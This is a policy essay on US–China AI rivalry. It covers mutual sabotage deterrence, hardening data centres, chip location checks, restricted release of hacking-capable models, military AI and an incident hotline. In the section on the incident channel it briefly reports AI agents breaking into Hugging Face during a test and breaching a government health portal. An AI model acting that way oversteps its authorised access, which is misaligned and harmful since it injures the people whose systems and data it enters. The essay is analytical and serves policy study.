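By Kydd's reasoning, hardening is evidence of aggressive aims only if a peaceful state would be less likely than an aggressive one to do it. Any company has reasons to keep out criminals, protect trade secrets and survive a power cut, so guards and backup generators are almost no evidence of aggressive aims. A secret bunker large enough for the biggest training runs would be stronger evidence, since few ordinary businesses would pay for one. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to accept a similar distinction, because they warn specifically against hardening that others could see as "a drastic escalation", but they do not say where ordinary security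 ends.

### RAND's case for resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of those RAND critics, gives almost the opposite advice. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. In case the promise fails, he says the United States should conceal, disperse, defend and harden parts of its AI infrastructure and add spare capacity, so that an attack would gain little. It should also watch Chinese AI closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The largest part of the plan concerns society as a whole and includes better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at working while important systems are down.

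Mazarr gives different advice partly because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. He also expects many of its benefits to take years to reach factories and armies. If so, there would be no single moment when one side could gain total dominance or the other would have to act. According to most of the reports he has seen, Chinese experts also regard the competition as gradual.

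He accepts that this could change if a clear threshold appeared and one side feared strategic defeat. A promise not to attack would then be hardest to keep, and he concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Protection would therefore have to come mostly from resilience.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at a broad range of tasks. The "rideout" strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Those countermeasures could weaken the third step in the argument for MAIM, because a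 state that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack the rival's laboratories.

Mueller argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a state cannot make its AI projects as safe as possible from attack and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. But Mueller thinks most protective measures for AI are less alarming than conventional weapons, because they give a state little power to attack anyone.

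Hardening the AI industry is difficult because it has many weak points, and an attacker can pick whichever one the defender neglected. Companies may also resist protections that slow them down. But Mueller notes that deliberate vulnerability would also be hard to arrange, because American AI is spread over many facilities and belongs mostly to private firms. The US government could not easily promise China that all of it would remain vulnerable to attack.

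### Could a rival tell when to act?

MAIM requires governments to recognise a bid for dominance in time to stop it, and to leave ordinary projects alone. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) doubts that they can. A government can count a rival's chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and efficient use of data, which satellites cannot photograph. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials by releasing R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American ones.

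Arnold has three other worries. A breakthrough might happen faster than spies can report it. The work takes place at many laboratories, some with several sites. And spying to monitor a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so the monitoring could itself cause a confrontation.

A government that sabotaged AI projects because of warning signs might often hit harmless ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that warning signs, such as a sudden purchase of chips, appear in 80% of those 50 and 20% of the other 950. The signs would then appear in 40 dangerous projects and 190 harmless ones. If the government sabotaged every project that showed them, about five in six of its targets would be harmless, and it would still miss ten bids for dominance.

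Inspections would improve those odds, which is a good argument for the transparency that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. They also reply that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous even without MAIM. That is true, but false alarms do more harm under a policy of sabotage.

#### Red lines

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. If the United States moves towards superintelligence gradually, China may never see a single step that seems to justify a war.

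Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. They add that vague red lines can deter. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival appears eager to test that threshold.

The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a state has to do something extraordinary to black out the American power grid, while an AI company could cross a vague line just by continuing its normal work. The company may also hand research over to AI gradually.

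#### Whether the threat is believable

Sabotaging an American or Chinese AI project means attacking a nuclear-armed country. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for nuclear retaliation after a severe cyberattack. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

The history of attacks on nuclear programmes supports these doubts. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. None of the targeted countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it decided not to, even though China did not test a bomb until 1964.

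That record is better evidence about open attacks than about covert ones, since nuclear powers hack one another regularly. The milder threats in MAIM are therefore much easier to believe than the severe ones. Ordinary cybersecurity is also more likely to defeat the milder threats.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely the whole sequence is. He divides it into three claims, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true:

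- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence (70%)
- China would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60%)
- the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how much could depend on hardening. If better protection cut each of the last two figures to 40%, the product would fall to about 11%.

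Delaney argues that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want remote data centres and less than the highest level of cybersecurity, while those who prefer the race should want early hardening and a commitment to severe retaliation. Mazarr's plan fits neither policy, because he would harden American AI while promising to leave China's alone.

### Which Cold War lesson applies

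Hendrycks and colleagues compare hardening to missile defence. They think the threat of sabotage restrains both sides in AI, as the threat of retaliation did in the Cold War, and that hardening would remove that restraint.

Mazarr compares hardening to protecting a retaliatory force. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because each side had a secure second strike and neither could gain by attacking first. MAIM reverses this by relying on each side's ability to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM works by pre-emption and say critics should not judge it by the assumptions of nuclear deterrence. But if so, the nuclear record, including the ABM Treaty, is weak support for the proposal.

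Protecting missile silos gave the other side little reason to act quickly, because a missile does not grow more powerful while it sits in its silo. Comparing AI projects to missiles overlooks that a protected project might keep improving until its owner no longer feared retaliation, which could give a rival reason to act sooner.

The missile-defence comparison has a different weakness. American interceptors threatened the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, which it needed for its survival, while hardening a data centre only reduces a rival's ability to sabotage it. China would still have its nuclear missiles, so losing the option of sabotage would endanger China only if the AI in the data centre could overcome those missiles or escape human control.

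Experts disagree about whether AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence work. James Fearon, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. He argues that a disarming strike would be enormously complex and that its planners could never rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off computer networks. If Fearon is right, hardening a data centre is more like protecting a factory than building a missile shield. But a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might still attack.

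#### When a data centre is also an ordinary business

Data centres also run services that have nothing to do with military power. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wants the US president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, partly because other industries depend on models built by only a few companies, and a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it. A government that took this view would find it hard to justify deliberately leaving the largest data centres open to sabotage.

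Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are almost impossible to tell apart and that inspectors who tried to do so might expose commercial and military secrets. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one month and train a more powerful model the next. A rival therefore has to guess what a building is for, and hardening the building may change that guess.

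To use invented numbers, suppose a rival rates the harm from being dominated at 1,000 and the harm it expects from retaliation for an open attack at 40. The expected benefit of attacking would be 1,000 multiplied by the chance that the attack works and by the chance that the project would otherwise bring dominance.

| Stage | Rival's estimate of the chance of dominance | Chance the attack works | Value of attacking, before the cost of 40 |
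|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 4% | 80% | 32 |
| During construction, if the rival is alarmed | 10% | 80% | 80 |
| After hardening, if the rival is alarmed | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| During construction, if the rival is not alarmed | 4% | 80% | 32 |
| After hardening, if the rival is not alarmed | 4% | 30% | 12 |

The rival gains from attacking only during construction, and only if it takes the work as a sign that the builder seeks dominance. Better locks and spare generators carry little of this risk, because they take weeks to install and are no sign of such an ambition. A bunker that takes six years to build is much riskier. Hardening would also fail to deter a rival that put the chance of dominance at 20%, because attacking even the finished site would then be worth 60.

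Attacks are harder to discourage when the attacker loses little by trying. If the rival would lose only 1 by attempting a deniable intrusion, the attempt would be worthwhile even with a 5% chance of success and a 4% chance of dominance. Mueller makes the same point in general terms in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Cybersecurity may therefore do more to limit the damage from such intrusions than to deter them.

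A government could start with the protections least likely to look like a bid for dominance. Backup power and spare capacity for hospitals, banks and other users would keep essential services running after an attack without enlarging anyone's biggest training project. The government could also offer inspections before burying its largest training site. Dispersing data centres is more ambiguous, because it makes services harder to disrupt but also makes it harder for a rival to see how far a project has advanced.

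### Keeping terrorists out while letting states in

Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to secure the weights of their most advanced models. A terrorist group that stole them might use them to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. But MAIM depends on rival states being able to spy on the same developers and disrupt their work. Their paper lists the theft of weights as an example of covert sabotage. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, explained that theft can serve the same purpose as damage because it narrows the gap between the two states.

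These aims conflict less than they seem to. A developer can make its weights extremely hard to copy and still leave its building exposed to missiles. Security can also be strong enough to stop a small group but not a large intelligence service. RAND's 2024 report *Securing Model Weights* describes five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Delaney is describing this intermediate kind of security when he says that supporters of MAIM should not pursue level 5.

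Defences that only a state can breach today may not keep terrorists out for long, however. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals and computers in about 150 countries. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves predict that AI will let small groups carry out attacks that only great powers could once manage.

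The security is also meant to stop some states, since the paper counts small pariah states as "rogue actors", along with terrorists. North Korea is one such state and has very capable hackers, so security that China could get through might not stop North Korea. And if China did steal a model, there would be a second copy to protect, perhaps in a less secure place.

Two serious arguments remain against making theft and intrusion as difficult as possible. One is that a rival unable to spy or interfere quietly may turn to missiles, which is why Delaney thinks weaker cybersecurity could make a MAIM regime less violent. The other is that a state has less reason to attack if it expects to keep up by stealing its rival's models, so securing the weights could make the race more frightening for whoever is behind.

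Inspections might answer the first objection by giving a rival information without access. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine a site and report only whether its owner was keeping to agreed limits. They call this speculative, and Arnold warns that such tools may not exist until after the dangerous period has begun. Sharing some of the benefits of AI could partly answer the second objection.

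Even so, the case for full security is stronger for model weights than for buildings. Nobody can recall a stolen model once copies have spread, and defences deliberately left weak enough to admit one intruder are likely to admit others. Leaving a data centre physically exposed gives a rival a way to stop a project, but it does not help terrorists obtain the model.

### Whether a government project would provoke China

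In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that such a project, if openly declared and aimed at superintelligence and lasting superiority, would invite the attack it was meant to make impossible. They picture a government compound in the desert, full of chips and top researchers, that satellites could easily find. Many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would not wait quietly for the United States to finish and dictate terms.

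The declared aim is the most provocative element. A company that builds a large data centre may only want to sell software, but a government that announces it is seeking a monopoly on power leaves much less doubt about its intentions. In the calculation above, such an announcement might raise the rival's estimate of dominance enough to make even a hardened site worth attacking.

But AI companies have been announcing similar ambitions for years. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on how a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage". China has not openly attacked American data centres in response. Its leaders may not believe the companies, or may find such statements less threatening from a business than from a government.

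In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests two other reasons. China might be content to let Americans build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. It might also doubt that Washington could control AGI developed by a private laboratory. A government project would remove that doubt, and would probably have tighter security, making copying harder.

The original Manhattan Project is an imperfect guide because it was secret, although Soviet spies found out about it. After the United States used the bomb in August 1945, Stalin greatly expanded his own programme but did not attack the American laboratories. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. This suggests that a rival is more likely to build its own programme than to sabotage its adversary's. But the Soviet Union had no practical way to bomb New Mexico in 1945, and China has many more ways to interfere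 with a data centre today.

Mueller advises the country in the lead to avoid overselling the military potential of AGI. A government could follow that advice by paying for safety research and better security at existing companies without announcing a race for supremacy. If it pursued supremacy under a less provocative name, though, Chinese intelligence might well find out, and the concealment would look like further evidence of hostile intent.

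## AI tools for defence and location checks on chips

Rivals could also object to AI security measures other than guarded laboratories. The US Congress wants exporters to check where advanced chips end up, AI companies have given their strongest hacking models to selected defenders first, and armed forces are adding AI to air defence and early warning. China has responded directly to the chip checks, but nearly everything written about how a rival would react to the other two measures is prediction.

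### Checking where chips are

American export rules bar the export of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy them through companies in other countries. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make exporters verify that their chips have not been diverted. The possible methods are data-centre inspections, company statements and location "pings", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

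In a typical ping, a trusted server sends a coded message that only one chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 km away. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, roughly 2,600 km away. A quick reply to the Singapore server therefore shows that the chip is not in China, but a slow reply proves little because network congestion can also cause delays.

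On 31 July 2025, eight days after a White House plan recommended exploring location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. It told the company to explain alleged "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened so that it could be sold in China. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, but it published no technical evidence.

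Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any. The bill's supporters say they want to stop smuggling. A check that reports a chip's location does not have to read the owner's data or switch the chip off.

The proposed law was not evidence that the H20 already contained anything hidden. China's concern about later chips is more reasonable. A chip that answers pings may need software from its manufacturer, and a Chinese customer cannot easily be sure that an update won't add a shutdown command. Inspections and written statements avoid that problem because they require no change to the chip.

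#### What happened to sales

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The summons probably contributed to the drop, since Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the chip. But the US government had blocked H20 sales from April to July, and China wanted its companies to use Chinese chips anyway.

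Later events suggest that the wish for self-reliance mattered more. Washington then allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said there was a "paucity" of Chinese orders for it and attributed this to China's efforts to develop competing chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

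In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article, a former congressman warns that new restrictions will strengthen China's chip industry. He voted in 1998 to regulate satellites as munitions, and afterwards foreign manufacturers began selling satellites with no American parts as "ITAR-free" (ITAR is the American arms-export code). He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. That growth may be a reaction to export controls in general, but the location checks were not yet law, so they cannot have caused much of it.

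#### What happened to the proposal

A House committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026 despite China's objections. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

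In July, after senators added the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced the American curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to keep all three measures in the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Both houses still had to pass the defence bill.

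The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the department could accept "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to move the chips before inspectors arrived. Surprise inspections would work better, but a host country might find them more intrusive than a location ping.

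Location checks also cannot reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, and the chips there will pass every location check. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to deal with this. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese-owned companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.

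Location checks do fairly well on the questions a minister might ask about any protective measure. They give the United States no means of attack unless somebody adds a shutdown command. They take months to introduce, which might encourage smugglers to hurry but gives China no reason to fight. Congress can repeal them, though Chinese buyers who have switched to Huawei may not come back. They are weakest on visibility, which Nvidia could improve by publishing the code that answers the pings.

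The summons was a commercial and political response. There is no sign that the proposal made China more willing to use force, so by the definition used here the proposal was not a provocation.

### Hacking models for selected defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. In September OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

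Repairing a software flaw and exploiting it begin with the same work. An AI model reads the code, finds a mistake, and often writes a short program that triggers it to prove the mistake is real. A defender uses that program to test the repair, while an attacker can develop it into a working attack. Even a published repair helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated.

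To illustrate the value of a head start, suppose common software contains 1,000 serious flaws and a new model can find 600 of them. The defenders chosen to use it first repair 450 before a rival has an equally good model.

- If the rival's model finds the same 600 flaws, only 150 still work.
- If it finds a random 60% of the 550 that remain, it has 330.
- If the rival steals the defenders' list, it gets the 150 unrepaired flaws at once and needs no model.

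In the first two cases, selective release leaves the rival with far fewer than 600 flaws. But the defenders' list of flaws would be extremely valuable to a spy, so the case for early access depends on how well the chosen organisations protect it.

#### Can a rival tell defence from attack?

Outsiders can find good evidence that a model has helped defenders by counting published repairs, seeing which organisations had access to the model, and measuring how long each repair took. This evidence cannot show that nobody used the model to attack, because a government that keeps a flaw secret leaves no repair to count. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for spying. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours of learning of them, which many Western analysts think helps its hackers.

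The clearest allied response to the release of Mythos Preview was a technical assessment rather than a protest. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, though such tests show only what a model can do.

No Chinese counter-measure aimed at either release appears to be on the public record. Chinese agencies may have responded in secret, and they were already developing hacking tools, so a new Chinese model would not by itself show that the American releases had provoked it. Bessent said that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models reportedly used in cyberattacks, according to 聯合新聞網's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, a Taiwanese news site's version of a Reuters report. A Chinese official could make the same argument about Mythos.

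Experts on AI security have paid less attention to how rivals would interpret American defences than to theft. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most. The top priority was a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and none of the top ten was about rivals' interpretations.

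These models have much more offensive use than chip checks do. They also work quickly, and although a company can cut off a customer's access within minutes, the customer will still know about the flaws it has already found. Repairs could even give a rival a slight reason to attack soon, since its spies may lose secret access to a foreign network once somebody fixes the flaw they were using. But the spies would seldom gain by attacking first, because an attack would also expose their access.

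Repairing software that both the United States and China use is the best reassurance available. When an American company fixes a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, Chinese hospitals and banks can install the fix too. Searching for flaws in software used only in China is less reassuring, because an American agency could do so and tell nobody. A company that wanted its programme to look defensive could publish how many flaws its model had found, how many remained unrepaired, and whether any government had received the list early.

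### AI in air defence, early warning and command

Suppose 60 attack drones approach a city at 180 km an hour and radar picks them up 30 km away, which gives the defenders ten minutes. If a crew needs 30 seconds to identify each drone and choose a weapon, it can deal with only 20 of them. Software that takes 5 seconds per drone could process all 60 in five minutes. The guns and interceptors could still miss, but no drone would get through because the crew was too busy to deal with it.

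Automated defences that act quickly can also kill the wrong people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The batteries relied heavily on automation, and their crews had seconds to question a mistaken classification. Current AI is much more complex than those systems and may identify aircraft better, but a crew with ten seconds to object would still struggle to catch an error.

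#### Whose decision time gets shorter

Faster early warning can give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, analysts need ten to confirm the launch, and officers need five to send orders, leaders have 15 minutes. Cutting the analysis to four minutes gives them 21. The extra time threatens nobody and may prevent a panicked response to a false alarm.

Faster attack planning has the opposite effect on the other side. A country that thinks its mobile missile launchers can hide for hours may feel safe waiting for clearer evidence in a crisis. If it believes a rival's AI can find and strike them within ten minutes, it may want to fire as soon as it sees a warning. Software that fuses radar, satellite and drone data can support both defence and attack, and an adversary will probably prepare for its use in an attack.

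Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that a race for military AI would leave less time to decide in a crisis, and that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to shoot. They also think a weaker state losing ground might automate its nuclear decisions. They cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. According to most accounts, a small crew still had to take the final step.

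It is uncertain whether machines would make worse decisions than people. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. Software that relied on the satellite data might have passed the warning on, but another officer might have done so too. Rendall and colleagues accept that delegating to AI could make some decisions more rational.

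Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the greater danger is moving too slowly. They note that the first of the United States' new missile submarines will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. AI might help an adversary find a weakness in such weapons sooner than that. They suggest preparing many different ways to strike back, but concede that this could "invite a destabilizing arms race". Because that warning is about deterrence by punishment, it is a weak argument against AI that only helps to shoot down incoming drones.

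There is some evidence that rivals want the same speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Liao's remark does not show that American air defences prompted the effort, since any army would like to decide faster than its enemy. He also says there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. There is no well-documented case of a state raising its alert level or building new weapons because a rival had added AI to its air defences.

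#### A promise of human control

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Neither government put this in a written statement. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

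The promise leaves open whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation. It would also be hard to check. Foreign observers can count missile launchers, but they cannot see whether the software waits for a person's approval, and an operator may be able to change that setting in seconds. Such a promise will do little to reassure a rival, although it may help officials at home who want to resist automation.

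A short-range battery guarding a city is therefore easier to justify than a command system that also chooses targets abroad. The battery could help cover an advancing army, as Egypt's missiles did in 1973, but by itself it cannot reach an adversary's capital or nuclear forces. A government could use AI to give its leaders earlier and better warning, keep AI out of nuclear launch orders, and say so publicly. Its rival could not fully verify the separation, but would have less reason to assume that a government with faster warning would also attack faster.

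### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Five days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for incidents and hold regular talks on AI. China confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

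A channel could help most with accidents that look like attacks. In July 2026, during a security test, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have suspected the US government.

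Suppose Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. It learns almost nothing from a phone call blaming an accident, because Washington would say that in either case. But suppose Washington would also share the agent's records and the means to shut it down after 80% of accidents and only 10% of deliberate attacks. If Beijing receives them, it should lower its estimate to about 5%. The channel's value therefore depends on what the two sides are willing to share. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well they protect sensitive information.

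He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end.

A hotline is useful only if the other side answers when relations are bad, and older hotlines have a mixed record. During the 1967 war, President Johnson used the Moscow hotline to explain that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship only to investigate, which may have prevented a misunderstanding. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

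Progress since September has been modest. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he hoped to work with China on the channel and compare methods of testing advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). 聯合新聞網 reported that the next round of talks would take place on 27 November. By early December, neither government appears to have published a result or said that the channel is working.

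The United States kept export controls out of the September proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), so the channel will do little about the dispute over chips. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, but it also excluded location checks, the only one of these measures that China has clearly protested against. The two governments could discuss the checks separately, beginning with whether Chinese engineers may examine the code that answers a ping.
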